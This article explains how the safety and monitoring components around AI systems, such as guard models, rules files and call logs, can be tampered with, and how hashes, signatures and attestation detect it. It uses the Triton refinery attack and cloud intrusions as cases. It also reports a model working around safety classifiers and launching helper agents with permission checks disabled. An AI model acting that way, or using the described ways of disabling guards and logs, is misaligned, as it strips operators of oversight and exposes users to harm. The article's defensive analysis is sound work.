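# Tampering with the safety and monitoring components of AI systems, and how it can be detected

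## Safety components in AI systems and what tampering with them means

Many companies that run AI systems add a safety component, a separate part that blocks, limits or watches what the main model does. It may be a filter that reads requests before the model answers them, a list of the actions the system may take, or a program that records the system's behaviour for people to review. The main system is the model or controller that does the useful work under the safety component's oversight. Industrial plants used this division long before AI systems did. In a refinery, for example, one controller runs the process and a separate safety controller shuts it down when conditions become dangerous.

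Tampering means changing the safety component, its rules, its connections or its records. Because the component is separate, an attacker can disable it while the main system keeps answering customers as before, and the operator may keep relying on the disabled component.

### A running example

Suppose a company sells an AI agent service to online shops. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools as well as write text, so this one can read customers' messages, look up orders and pay refunds. The service has five parts:

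- The main model reads each message and writes a reply or proposes an action.
- The guard model, a smaller trained model, labels every message and every proposed action as allowed or not.
- The rules file holds the settings: which tools the agent may use, the largest refund it may pay without a person's approval, how suspicious a message must score before the guard blocks it.
- The connection is ordinary program code. It carries messages to the guard, carries the verdicts back, and then releases or withholds the main model's output.
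- The log keeps a record of messages, verdicts and actions.

An intruder who gained write access to the company's servers, for example with a stolen password, could replace the guard with a model that labels everything as allowed, or edit the rules file to raise the refund limit. The intruder could also change the connection so that some messages bypass the guard or reach it only in shortened form, or so that its verdicts have no effect. They could stop the log or delete entries from it. None of these changes would alter the main model.

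A small change to the rules file can affect many agents. MITRE, a US non-profit, describes this technique in *Modify AI Agent Configuration*, an entry in its catalogue of attackers' methods. According to the entry, an altered configuration file stays in effect after the agent that first loaded it has stopped, and it affects every agent that shares the file. The entry covers changes that remove the requirement for a person to approve harmful actions. In the example, one edited line would affect every shop that uses the service.

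### How separate the parts are in deployed systems

Real services are more complex than this example, but they can also separate a model from its safeguards. On 1 September 2026 the AI company Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to the general public, while Claude Mythos 5.1 is available only to vetted people and organisations. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes them as "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) confirms that the two have the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model.

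Fable 5.1's safeguards handle requests about hacking in two stages. A probe, a very small classifier, screens all traffic by reading the main model's activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes). Anything the probe flags as related to cybersecurity goes to a separate language model, and the two results together determine whether the request is blocked. On most interfaces, a blocked request then goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

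Anthropic's own tests indicate how much depends on these components. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 built working exploits for known flaws in the Firefox 147 browser in 245 of 250 trials, in a test setup that lacked some of the browser's defences. Anthropic reported no cyber capability results for Fable 5.1 because the classifiers fired so consistently in those tests that it performed almost the same as Opus 4.8. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 have the same weights, so the difference between them comes from the components around the model.

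Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, give the inner workings of an earlier guard of this type, built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and aimed at questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe scores every exchange while the model is still writing. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier, which the team made by further training of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, scores the exchange too. The final score is a weighted sum:

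*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

About 5.5% of traffic reached the second stage. The safety components are only partly separate from Sonnet 4.5, because the probe works on that model's own activations and would be of little use with a different model. The second classifier is a separate model. A few thresholds and weights combine the probe and the second classifier, and the protection depends on these settings as much as on either classifier.

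Operators also replace guards while the main model stays in service. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, past its safeguards. Anthropic repaired this with a newly trained classifier that, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. This is good engineering, but any operator who can update a guard has a path for putting new guards into the running service, and has to protect that path.

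The rules may be stored somewhere other than where they are in the running example. Sharma and colleagues, who introduced this family of guards in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), wrote a "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content and used it to generate training data for the classifiers. An intruder's edits to that document would have no effect until the next training run. In other systems, settings take effect immediately, and customers control some of them. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* advises customers who connect their own software to Fable 5 to set up the re-routing of blocked requests themselves, either through a feature on the server or in their own code. That setting determines only where a request goes after the classifiers have blocked it.

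### What tampering is not

Most published work on guard models is about evasion, which means using a crafted input to get past an unaltered safety component. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who scattered a forbidden question among harmless text, or who had the model answer in coded language. In their main test of the Sonnet 4.5 guard, which also measured evasion, red-teamers (people who attack a system at its owner's invitation) spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability. The team called a vulnerability high-risk only if it drew answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The result is good evidence about evasion, but it doesn't cover tampering because every attempt was a query to an unaltered guard.

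Evading a guard and tampering with it also differ in how they affect the main model. Disguising a request to evade the guard tends to make the main model worse at its job. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two such disguises to Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. Someone who alters the guard gets the main model at full strength, as does everyone else who uses the service afterwards. The remedies differ too. A company can counter an evasion with a better guard, as with Fable 5 in June, but if an intruder has removed the guard, retraining doesn't help, and the company first has to discover the removal.

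MITRE recently drew a similar line in general computer security. Its ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, long had a single category called Defense Evasion, which version 19 split in two in April 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28*, by the security vendor D3 Security, summarises the first category, Stealth, as covering attackers who hide malicious activity within legitimate behaviour. MITRE characterises the second, Defense Impairment, by "direct interference with defensive systems". Tampering with a guard model fits Defense Impairment well, though a crafted prompt fits Stealth only loosely. Attackers have long tampered with defences in ordinary break-ins, and MITRE's *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026) lists many groups that have switched off or weakened security software.

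An operator who turns off its own guard is not tampering, though the system may end up in the same state as after an attack. Anthropic, for example, ran its cyber tests on Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off to measure the underlying model. The difference is permission, which cannot be determined by inspecting the guard. A check that only tests whether the guard is on will therefore raise false alarms during legitimate tests and miss a guard that is on but altered. A more useful check compares the state of the system with the state that somebody with authority approved. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) makes permission part of its definition of integrity, which is freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications". The paper deals mostly with the main model, whose training data an attacker might poison. A guard model is also trained, so the same danger applies to it.

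The main model can also get around its own safeguards. While monitoring its internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rare cases of it launching helper agents with permission checks disabled. These occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. Some of the same defences would help against both outsiders and the main model, but the main model doesn't have to break in first, and it handles the data that the guard inspects.

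### Five conditions for protection

For the guard in the running example to protect the shops, five things have to be true at the same moment.

1. *The approved component is loaded.* If an intruder has swapped the guard for one that labels everything as allowed, the rest of the service can run perfectly and still pay any refund a fraudster asks for. The copy that matters is the one running in memory. An untouched file on the disk is no help if the machine is running something else.

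2. *Every request reaches it.* An altered connection might send one customer's messages straight to the main model. The guard would go on judging everybody else's messages correctly. In a staged design such as Anthropic's, this condition applies to the first stage, since the second receives only a small share of traffic by design.

3. *It sees the true data.* Suppose the connection passes on a customer's message without the attachment, and the instruction to pay a false refund is in the attachment. The guard then gives the right verdict on the wrong text. Evidence that context matters comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who replaced separate classifiers for inputs and outputs with one that reads each output together with its input. High-risk vulnerabilities fell from 0.0187 to 0.0089 per thousand attack queries. Part of that gain may be due to the larger classifier that now read the outputs,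 but an intruder who cut the context away again would be undoing work that the designers did on purpose.

4. *Its verdicts are as specified.* The guard may be the approved one, with every message arriving whole, and still label a refund of 5,000 euros as allowed because someone has added a zero to the limit in the rules file. A subtler case is a guard that learned a hidden exception from poisoned training data before anyone approved it.

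5. *Its verdicts are enforced.* Here the guard correctly labels the refund as not allowed, and the connection pays it anyway. Engineers create this state deliberately when they try out a new guard in "shadow" mode, which normally means that it scores live traffic while its verdicts have no effect on users. The log fills up with correct verdicts and nobody is any safer for it.

An attacker needs to break only one of these conditions, and can choose the one that the operator watches least. Some alterations break more than one. If the operator counts the rules file as part of the approved component, an edited refund limit breaks the first condition, and a check on the component will find it. If the rules file is not counted, the edit shows up only in the verdicts. Someone therefore has to decide what the component includes before it can be checked.

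The list omits the log because the log doesn't block anything. It lets people discover when one of the five conditions has been broken, which gives an intruder a good reason to alter it too. If the safety component is a monitor that only raises alarms, the fifth condition is instead that the alarm reaches a person or program that acts on it.

### Why nobody notices

A safety component acts only when something goes wrong, so until then a service behaves the same whether or not the component works. *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (December 2017), an analysis of the malware behind the Triton attack, makes this point about industrial safety controllers. It was published by ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems, which is now part of the cybersecurity agency CISA. The report says that "a degraded safety system will not cause a correctly functioning process to misbehave",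 because the safety system does not control the process. The danger comes when the process fails too, by accident or because the same attacker makes it fail.

Guard models have the same property. In a trial on live traffic between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, the Sonnet 4.5 guard flagged 0.05% of queries, so 1,999 of every 2,000 would have gone through just the same without it.

Suppose the shops' guard refuses messages at that rate and the service handles 1,000 of them a day. If messages are independent, the chance that a healthy guard refuses nothing on a given day is 0.9995 to the power of 1,000, or about 61%, so a day without refusals is little evidence that the guard has failed. That chance falls to 5% only after about 6,000 messages, which is nearly a week of traffic. A large operator handles 6,000 messages very quickly, so it could soon detect a total loss of the guard if somebody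 watches the count. But a count of refusals would not reveal an alteration that lets one customer's messages through and leaves the guard checking all the others.

Complaints will not reveal that a guard is gone either. Guards miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones, and Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. The honest users best placed to notice a missing guard are those whose harmless requests it used to block, and they have no reason to complain because the service now works better for them.

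### Hashes and digital signatures

Tampering is hard to detect from the service's behaviour, so the obvious alternative is to inspect the component itself. Most ways of doing this use two tools from ordinary computer security.

A hash function computes a fixed-length string, called a hash, from a file of any size. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, while changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as the first. The company in the example can therefore store the hashes of its approved guard model and rules file, then later recompute them and compare. If a hash differs, the file has changed. This comparison is called an integrity check. The stored hashes must be kept out of an intruder's reach, because someone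 who can overwrite both a file and its stored hash can make them match.

A digital signature addresses that weakness by tying the hash to a secret. The person who approves the guard holds a private key, which is a long secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Signing software combines the file's hash with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can verify that the signature fits this exact file and was made with the private key. An intruder who edits the file cannot produce a valid signature for the edited version without the private key, so the check fails.

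The scheme then depends on who can use the private key. ICS-CERT noted that newer versions of the safety controller under attack accepted only signed programming, but called this "at best" a stop-gap because the signing credentials were on the same workstation an intruder would use. A signature also does not expire when someone finds a flaw in what it covers. If Anthropic had signed the classifier that Fable 5 carried before the June repair, an intruder could put the old classifier back and still pass a simple signature check.

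Hashes and signatures mainly help verify the first of the five conditions. They also help with the fourth, but only for the rules file, and only if the operator includes that file in the check. The operator can add the connection's code as well, but a correct hash for the guard doesn't show that any requests reach it. A correct file on disk also doesn't show what the machine is running. Remote attestation, a signed statement from the machine's hardware or platform about its software, is meant to provide that evidence.

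## Recorded attacks on safety and monitoring components

The best documented attack on a safety component took place in 2017 at an oil refinery in Saudi Arabia. In the attack, called Triton after the malware used, intruders altered the industrial safety controller that shuts the plant down in an emergency and left the plant itself running. Although the controller was not an AI system, the attack is still the closest precedent for tampering with a guard model. Much less has been documented about attacks on AI services, and most of it concerns intruders in rented cloud accounts.

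### The refinery's safety controllers

Petro Rabigh is a refinery and petrochemical complex on the Red Sea, founded as a joint venture of the oil company Saudi Aramco and Sumitomo Chemical of Japan. The security company FireEye, whose subsidiary Mandiant investigated the attack, did not name the plant in its public report. E&E News, a US energy news service, identified the plant in March 2019.

The plant used Triconex safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric. These controllers read temperature and pressure from their own sensors, according to Midnight Blue (2018), a security firm that analysed the malware. When a reading passes a dangerous threshold, the controller overrides the normal process control without human approval, for example by closing a valve.

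Each controller has three main processors, which run the same control program separately, each with its own clock and power regulation. At intervals they compare their data and their programs. If one processor's sensor reading differs from the other two, the controller uses the majority value and corrects the third. The designers intended this to keep the controller working through temporary faults and broken parts, not to detect intruders, but the comparison eventually revealed the attack.

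A physical key switch on the controller determines whether anyone can load a new program. ICS-CERT advised owners to turn the key to its "program" position only when they had to. At Petro Rabigh, the keys were in that position during the attack. The controllers also raised alarms on the operators' screens. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), funded by the US Department of Energy, reports that the operators dismissed the alarms because their procedures required them to acknowledge such alarms only once a day.

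### What the intruders changed

By May 2017, the intruders had entered the company's office network through a badly configured firewall. Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) reports that Rob Lee, the head of the industrial security company Dragos, dated their first entry to 2014. From the office network they reached an engineering workstation, an ordinary Windows computer that the plant's engineers used to program the safety controllers. The workstation corresponds to the path by which an AI company updates its guard model.

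Triton added code to the controller's firmware, the built-in software that runs underneath the control program. The intruders could then read and change the controller's memory and run further code on it whenever they chose. Turning the key back to its normal position would not have locked them out. The attack broke the first of the five conditions for protection, because the controller was no longer running the approved software.

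Their plans from there are less certain. The US government alleges that the intruders wanted to damage the refinery and injure people nearby by making the safety systems stop working while appearing to operate normally. In January 2018, Midnight Blue called their intent speculative and noted that nobody had recovered a final, destructive program, apparently because the attack was discovered while the intruders were still preparing.

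Circumstantial evidence suggests that the intruders meant to cause harm, not just halt production. They had also broken into the system that runs the refinery's process, and they tried several times to load particular control logic onto the safety controllers. Someone who only wanted to halt production could have shut the controllers down. According to ICS-CERT's analysis, a disabled safety controller leads to harm only if the process also goes wrong, and these intruders were in a position to disable the controllers and disrupt the process.

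Julian Gutmanis, a security specialist who worked on the investigation, said the worst case was a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide gas, and that explosions were also possible. Midnight Blue was more cautious, noting that a refinery has further protections, such as blast dampers, alarms and emergency procedures, and that an attacker would need detailed knowledge of the particular plant to get past them all.

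### The June shutdown

The intruders' first attempt, in early June 2017, failed within minutes. They loaded an early version of the malware onto one controller, which detected a fault and shut down part of the refinery. The refinery was out of operation for about a week. Idaho National Laboratory dates the shutdown to Friday 2 June, while Gutmanis and E&E News say it happened on a Saturday.

Nobody identified an attack, and accounts of why differ on several points. The parties had reasons to tell the story in their own favour. According to Gutmanis, Schneider Electric collected logs and diagnostics from the controller, examined its mechanics, and fixed what it took to be a mechanical problem. E&E News likewise reported that Schneider's specialists ran tests at the plant before taking the controller to a laboratory, where they found nothing very unusual.

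Schneider told Dark Reading that it had not been on site and that the plant's staff had removed the main processors and sent them to Schneider's laboratory in California. Disconnecting the processors from power had cleared their memory, so the laboratory could not conclude that a cyberattack was the cause. It could only test whether the processors performed their safety function. They did, and Schneider sent them back.

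If Schneider's version is right, the laboratory's hardware test was accurate but could not have revealed the tampering. It showed that the processor worked with the proper software, and the improper software was already gone. The plant's staff had erased the evidence by unplugging the processor and sending it for repair, as people normally do with a part that seems faulty.

Investigators could also have looked for evidence on the engineering workstation. Idaho National Laboratory reports that the intruders had installed a back door there on 29 May, several days before the shutdown. According to CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019), the June inquiry covered mechanics and engineering but not security. An inquiry that included the workstation would have had a fair chance of finding the intruders. They remained in the network for two more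 months, and Gutmanis said they ran their programs several times between June and July.

### The August shutdown

On the evening of 4 August 2017, six of the plant's safety controllers, all infected with the malware, forced an emergency shutdown. The engineers in the control room saw nothing wrong on their screens or on the plant floor.

This time the investigation went further. Engineers noticed unusual traffic from the office network to the engineering workstations, which the plant normally kept separate, and the company called in a team from Saudi Aramco, including Gutmanis. At first the team could not rule out an insider. Then it found the attackers' tools on an engineering workstation. Gutmanis told CyberScoop that the attackers had grown complacent after so long in the network and had left the tools behind. He also said that investigators found other malware, unrelated to Triton, that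 had been there for years.

When the intruders realised the company had spotted them, they deleted traces of Triton from the workstations and tried to keep their access. The company changed passwords and began sending login codes to employees' phones, but the intruders had altered the phone numbers in some of its contact lists. The company was relying on records that the intruders could edit, which is the same weakness as a stored hash that an intruder can overwrite.

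The refinery resumed operations on 14 August. Idaho National Laboratory puts the lost revenue at about $938,000. That looks low for a company with more than $9 billion in annual sales, or about $25 million a day, unless most of the complex kept running.

### How the controllers noticed

In its first report, published on 14 December 2017, FireEye wrote that the controllers had shut down "when application code between redundant processing units failed a validation check" (quoted in CircleID, 2017). The processors compared the programs they were running, found a mismatch, and stopped the plant.

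Triconex controllers also continuously compare the firmware running in memory with the stored copy. This integrity check should have caught the alteration more directly. ICS-CERT found that the malware altered the check, and Idaho National Laboratory explains that the controller would then report no fault even though the running firmware no longer matched the stored copy. The check ran on the same processor as the firmware it was checking, so an intruder with full control of that processor could switch it off.

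The comparison between processors was harder to disable because it involved more than one of them. FireEye describes it as a comparison of application code, which is a separate layer from the firmware, and the malware first entered the controller disguised as an ordinary application program. That may be why the comparison still triggered after the intruders had disabled the other check.

Comparing redundant copies does not reliably detect tampering, because it only reveals differences between the processors. If all three had carried the same altered program, the comparison would have found no difference and the refinery would have kept running. The case for several independent monitors depends on the copies being hard to alter together, and these three processors received their programs from the same workstation.

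The attackers' own mistakes mattered at least as much. The FireEye report *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping* (Miller, Brubaker and colleagues, 2019) describes the shutdown as inadvertent. Sources told E&E News that the intruders had wanted to keep quiet access to the controllers and wait for the right moment. ICS-CERT's first analysis noted that the malware seemed to have bugs, but deliberately described it as if it worked perfectly because its makers might have fixed them since. The plant twice detected a faulty version of Triton, and it is unknown whether it would have detected a working one.

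The controllers were built to fail closed, so when they detected the mismatch, they stopped the refinery instead of only recording an error. In June, the shutdown forced the plant to examine the controller, although the examination went wrong. If the controllers had only issued a warning message, what happened to the alarms on the operators' screens might well have happened to it too.

Idaho National Laboratory reviewed the published accounts and found 41 signs that preceded the August shutdown, 14 of which it judged fairly easy to notice. The signs included odd remote logins and traffic to the controllers outside working hours. The laboratory estimated that the company could have understood the attack in under ten days if it had noticed these signs. These judgements were made in hindsight by a programme set up to promote this kind of monitoring. The intruders mostly used the same remote-access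 tools as the plant's administrators, so many of the signs would have looked like ordinary work at the time.

### Why a check at start-up would have missed it

Triton altered the controller's firmware only in working memory and did not change the stored copy. ICS-CERT reported in December 2017 that the stored copy could not be changed, and added in its February 2019 update that a full reset removes the alteration. Midnight Blue's description differs slightly, placing the firmware in a type of memory that the manufacturer's own update tool can rewrite.

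Many integrity checks run only when a machine starts and loads its stored software. Such a check would have passed on a controller altered by Triton, because the stored firmware was genuine and restarting the controller to run the check would have wiped the malware from memory.

The same could happen to the guard model in the running example. Suppose a server loads the guard on 1 March and the hash matches. On 2 March an intruder alters the copy in memory. The server does not restart until the end of the month, when it loads the guard again and the hash matches again. Both checks were correct, but the shops had no protection for almost the whole time between them.

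Frequent restarts would shorten that gap, but the intruder can make the same change again as long as the route to the component stays open. This is roughly what happened at Petro Rabigh, where the processors came back from California with clean memories while the attackers still controlled the plant's workstation. A restart also destroys the best evidence that something was wrong, so an operator who suspects tampering has a reason to copy the memory first.

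Even owners who knew what to look for had difficulty checking a controller's running software for tampering. ICS-CERT published a detection rule for the malware's files, but it ran only on ordinary computers, not on a Triconex controller. To check the controller itself, owners had to send data from it to Schneider Electric, which reported back on each system, according to ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)*. From February 2019, Schneider required a support contract for this service.

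### Who was responsible

Iran was the first suspect, because it had an obvious motive and investigators found signs that a group linked to its government had probed Petro Rabigh's networks. But in October 2018 FireEye linked the attackers to a research institute in Moscow, the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics. Part of the evidence was that someone using an internet address registered to the institute had been reading public reports about Triton.

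According to CyberScoop, FireEye's "high confidence" attribution covered other tools that the group used, but not Triton itself. FireEye acknowledged that it had no specific evidence that the institute had developed Triton, and inferred from the institute's stated mission that the institute probably had the expertise. FireEye also could not rule out that employees had acted without the institute's knowledge, though it thought this less plausible.

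The US government went further in March 2022, when it unsealed an indictment of Evgeny Viktorovich Gladkikh, a programmer at the same institute. The Department of Justice alleges in its press release, *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, that he and others installed Triton at the refinery between May and September 2017 and that the malware caused a fault that led to both emergency shutdowns. It also alleges that in 2018 the group researched similar refineries in the United States and tried unsuccessfully to break into the computers of the company that owned them. The three charges carry maximum sentences of twenty, twenty and five years. No court had tested these allegations when the department announced them.

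Technical checks shut down the refinery for the second time in August 2017, but they could not identify the culprit. To do that, investigators had to combine evidence from many places outside the controller, and the charges became public more than four years after the shutdown.

### Intruders in cloud AI accounts

Tampering with an AI service in the cloud can be much simpler than this. Many companies rent access to models from a cloud provider, for example through Bedrock, a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS). Part of the safety component is then a set of account settings. A customer can set up a guardrail, which filters what goes into and comes out of the model, and can choose to log the text of every model call. Anyone who logs in with sufficient permissions can remove the guardrail or stop the logging without using malware or changing the model.

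Intruders have shown particular interest in logs. In May 2024 the security company Sysdig described attackers who used stolen cloud credentials to run language models at their victims' expense and checked whether the account was recording its model calls. Later that year it described attackers switching the recording off. In October 2024 another security company, Permiso, reported that victims it had helped had never turned this logging on, so they could not see what intruders had asked the models. To find out, Permiso exposed one of its own credentials with logging enabled and watched how people used it. Attackers' habits may have changed since 2024.

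The reports are better evidence about logging than about guardrails. An intruder who only wants free use of a model has little reason to delete the customer's guardrail, because Bedrock applies the guardrail only to calls that specify it, unless the customer has made it compulsory. Deleting it makes more sense for someone who wants to change how the customer's own service treats its users, such as the fraudster in the running example seeking false refunds. That kind of tampering is more worrying, and the 2024 accounts contain little evidence of it.

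AWS records changes to these settings in a separate audit log of administrative actions, which is on by default and keeps the last 90 days for the customer to search. When somebody deletes a guardrail or turns off the logging of model calls, the audit log records the action, the time and the account identity that performed it.

The log entry is useful only if someone reads it, and it does not show that the change was unauthorised. If the attacker used stolen credentials, the entry contains the identity of a legitimate employee or program. The operator has to compare the entry with the approved changes before it drops out of the searchable history.

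Bedrock does not log the text of model calls unless the customer turns logging on, so an account whose logging an intruder has switched off looks the same as one whose owner never switched it on. Only the audit entry for the change distinguishes them.

### The LiteLLM compromise

In March 2026 an attack that began with a compromised security scanner, a tool that developers run to find weaknesses in their software, spread to LiteLLM. LiteLLM is a gateway, software through which many firms route their calls to language models from different providers. In the running example it would sit in the connection, where a tampered version could skip the guard for some requests or ignore its verdicts.

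Reports of the LiteLLM incident describe stolen credentials but not altered guardrails, so it does not count as a recorded case of tampering with an AI safety component. The thieves apparently valued passwords and keys more than control over the models' answers. However, stolen keys can enable later tampering, because an intruder with the right key can change a customer's settings without returning to the gateway.

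Developers give a security scanner broad access because they trust it to protect them, and in this case the attackers used that access to reach the next product. An operator who adds checking tools also adds software that somebody can compromise.

### How often it happens

There seems to be no published measurement of how often outsiders tamper with the safety components of AI systems. Counting the known cases would not give a reliable figure, because most of them became known when something went wrong for the attacker. Petro Rabigh learned of Triton because the malware caused a fault in August. An earlier shutdown, in June, had been taken for a mechanical failure, and would probably still be recorded as one if the August attempt had worked as intended.

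The small number of public cases is weak evidence that tampering with safety and monitoring components is rare. In April 2019 Miller and colleagues confirmed that FireEye had found the group behind Triton at a second critical infrastructure facility, but the intrusion doesn't prove that the group altered a safety controller there. A company that uses an AI service but doesn't log its model calls and never reviews its audit log could lose its guardrail without noticing, and so have nothing to report.

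## The case for cryptographic proof that a component is unaltered

The safety controllers at Petro Rabigh exposed the intruders largely because the intruders made mistakes. Supporters of cryptographic proof want a check that works even against an attacker who makes no mistakes. Someone approves a specific guard model, rules file and connecting program, and records their hashes. Before trusting the component, the operator compares its files' hashes with the recorded ones and rejects any file that doesn't match.

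Comparing hashes works even if the defender doesn't know what the attacker did. If an intruder alters the guard to let through only one customer's refunds, a tester would have to guess which customer to try, but the hash changes just as it would if the intruder had replaced the whole guard.

In *Governable AI*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) argue that even an AI with unlimited intelligence and the worst possible intentions could break a cryptographic system only by trying every key. They estimate that if all 8 billion people on Earth each contributed a 128-core processor that tested one key per core per clock cycle, the search for a 256-bit key would take about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years.

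That figure overstates the margin, because it applies to guessing a 256-bit secret. The best known attack on Ed25519, one of the signature schemes the paper lists, takes roughly 2¹²⁸ steps, which the same computers could finish in about 3.5 billion years. A large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, would need far less time. But an intruder today has no practical way to forge a signature or to make an altered guard match the approved hash. They have to use another method, such as stealing the signing key or altering the program that compares the hashes.

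Most of the engineering therefore goes into where the comparison happens, which copy it examines and who controls it.

### A signed release

The company in the running example first lists everything in the safety component: the guard's code and weights, the rules file and the connection. Signing software then writes a manifest, which lists each file's path and hash, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*. A single signature on the manifest covers every file in it.

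A signature protects only the files listed in the signed manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates and configuration files that accompany a model. The publisher had signed only some of the files, such as the weights, so the signature check didn't catch the attack. Signing the whole bundle and checking it when the model runs would prevent this, but publishers of open models rarely do so because they expect users to edit the templates and configuration files.

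Someone also has to control the signing. Wang and colleagues propose two offline terminals, one for signing the safety component and one for signing its rules, each switched on only when in use. The private key stays inside a chip in a USB device. The terminal sends the chip a hash of the new rules, and the chip returns a signature. The owner can then copy the signed rules over any network, since the receiving machine would detect a change made on the way.

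The scheme can also require several people to sign. If two of three managers had to sign any change to the shops' refund limit, an intruder who had stolen only one manager's USB device could not raise the limit. The receiving program can also check the version number of new rules and reject any lower than the current one, so that an intruder cannot reinstall old rules that are validly signed but have a known gap.

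Many developers avoid keeping a long-lived signing key. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, ties a signature to the signer's login identity and records it in a public log, according to *Sentry* (2025). A company that monitors the log can spot a signature in its name that none of its staff made.

### Measured start-up

A signature is useful only if some program checks it, and an intruder who controls the operating system can alter that program. Engineers therefore start checking before the operating system runs. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes how this works. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, published it in January 2023 as an informational document rather than as a standard.

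In their example, the first program to run sits in read-only memory, where other software cannot rewrite it. It measures the bootloader (the small program that starts the operating system) before handing over control. The bootloader then measures the kernel, the core of the operating system, before starting it. The kernel can measure an application in the same way, and on the company's server that application would be the guard.

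The order matters because an altered program that measured itself could report the hash of the genuine version. Each program must also be unable to change what the previous one recorded about it. Many machines keep the record in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip. Software cannot write a value of its choice into the chip's registers for these measurements. It can only submit a new measurement, which the chip combines with what is already there:

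new value = Hash(old value, new measurement)

The register's final value depends on every measurement and on their order. An intruder could alter the kernel so that it reports any guard as genuine, but the bootloader measures the altered kernel before it runs. The kernel can then submit further measurements, but nobody knows a practical way to choose them so that the register returns to the approved value. The intruder could alter the bootloader instead, but the program in read-only memory measures that. Nothing measures the read-only program or the chip, so they are the root of trust.

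A TPM only stores the record of measurements. Birkholz and colleagues note that other software has to collect and supply them. A server with an altered kernel will start and operate normally unless each boot stage also refuses to start an unapproved next stage, or another computer reads the record and refuses to interact with the server.

### The load-time check in Governable AI

Wang and colleagues' design uses refusal at each stage. It places a small program, the rule enforcement module, between an AI and the equipment the AI controls. In their main example, an AI driving a car proposes commands for the steering, motors and brakes, and the module checks each command against rules such as a maximum steering angle for the current speed. The module then passes the command on, changes it to a permitted one or drops it.

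The module is much simpler than a guard model. It contains no trained parts, and its rules cannot use probabilities, so its developers can test it exhaustively. They can also show that its verdicts match its specification, which nobody can yet do for a trained guard that reads ordinary language.

The module and its rules file are signed, and the Linux kernel checks a file's signature whenever a program tries to run or read the file. The start-up chain is meant to ensure that the kernel itself is genuine. When the team altered the module, the kernel refused to run it and logged an invalid signature; it also refused to open an altered rules file, logging an invalid hash. According to the paper, the kernel also refuses a file whose signature has been removed.

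The team also had another program try to reach the car's controls directly. The kernel blocked it because only the module had permission to use them. This test matters as much as the other two, since an intruder who can bypass the module and send commands directly doesn't need to alter it. All three tests were demonstrations on a prototype, and the paper doesn't report how often the team repeated them.

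Wang and colleagues also offer a formal proof that every command reaching the car will be acceptable. Part of the proof relies on a digital signature's ordinary guarantee that the loaded module and rules are the signed ones. The rest depends on the assumption that people can write rules that, if fully enforced, prevent serious harm. Wang and colleagues leave the quality of the rules to experts and lawmakers.

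The paper also assumes that the AI and the equipment are on physically separate devices and that all attacks come through software or networks. The adversary in the paper is the AI itself, but an outsider who breaks in over the network would face the same checks. Because the paper excludes physical attacks, those checks would not apply to a technician with a key to the server room.

The kernel checks a file when a program opens it. If an attacker later changed the module in memory, as the Triton intruders did with the controller's firmware, the file and its signature would remain intact. The design relies on a genuine kernel to prevent such changes, but even a genuine kernel can have a flaw that an attacker could exploit.

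### Remote attestation

In the checks described so far, a machine examines its own software. If an intruder controls the company's server, its report that all checks passed is weak evidence. With remote attestation, another computer determines whether the software has been altered.

Birkholz and colleagues distinguish three roles. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier compares the evidence with reference values, usually the approved measurements. The relying party uses the verifier's result to decide whether to deal with the attester. For the shops, the attester would be the server that runs the guard, and the company could run the verifier on a separate machine. The relying party might be the payment system, which would refuse to pay refunds authorized by a server that had not passed verification.

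An exchange goes like this:

1. The verifier sends the attester a nonce, a random number that nobody can predict and that it has not used before.
2. Protected hardware in the attester combines the nonce with the measurements and signs them, using a key that ordinary software on the machine cannot read.
3. The verifier checks the signature against the hardware maker's certificate, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurements with the reference values.
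4. The verifier reports the result to the relying party, which then accepts or refuses the connection.

The nonce, a new number for each exchange, prevents replay. Without it, an intruder could save a good report, alter the guard and keep sending the saved report. The nonce reveals the replay because the saved report contains the wrong number.

A nonce shows only that the signature is recent. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a machine may have taken the measurements long before signing them, for instance at start-up. A fresh report can therefore miss a change made to memory after the measurement, just as a start-up check would. Requesting reports more often doesn't help unless the memory is measured again.

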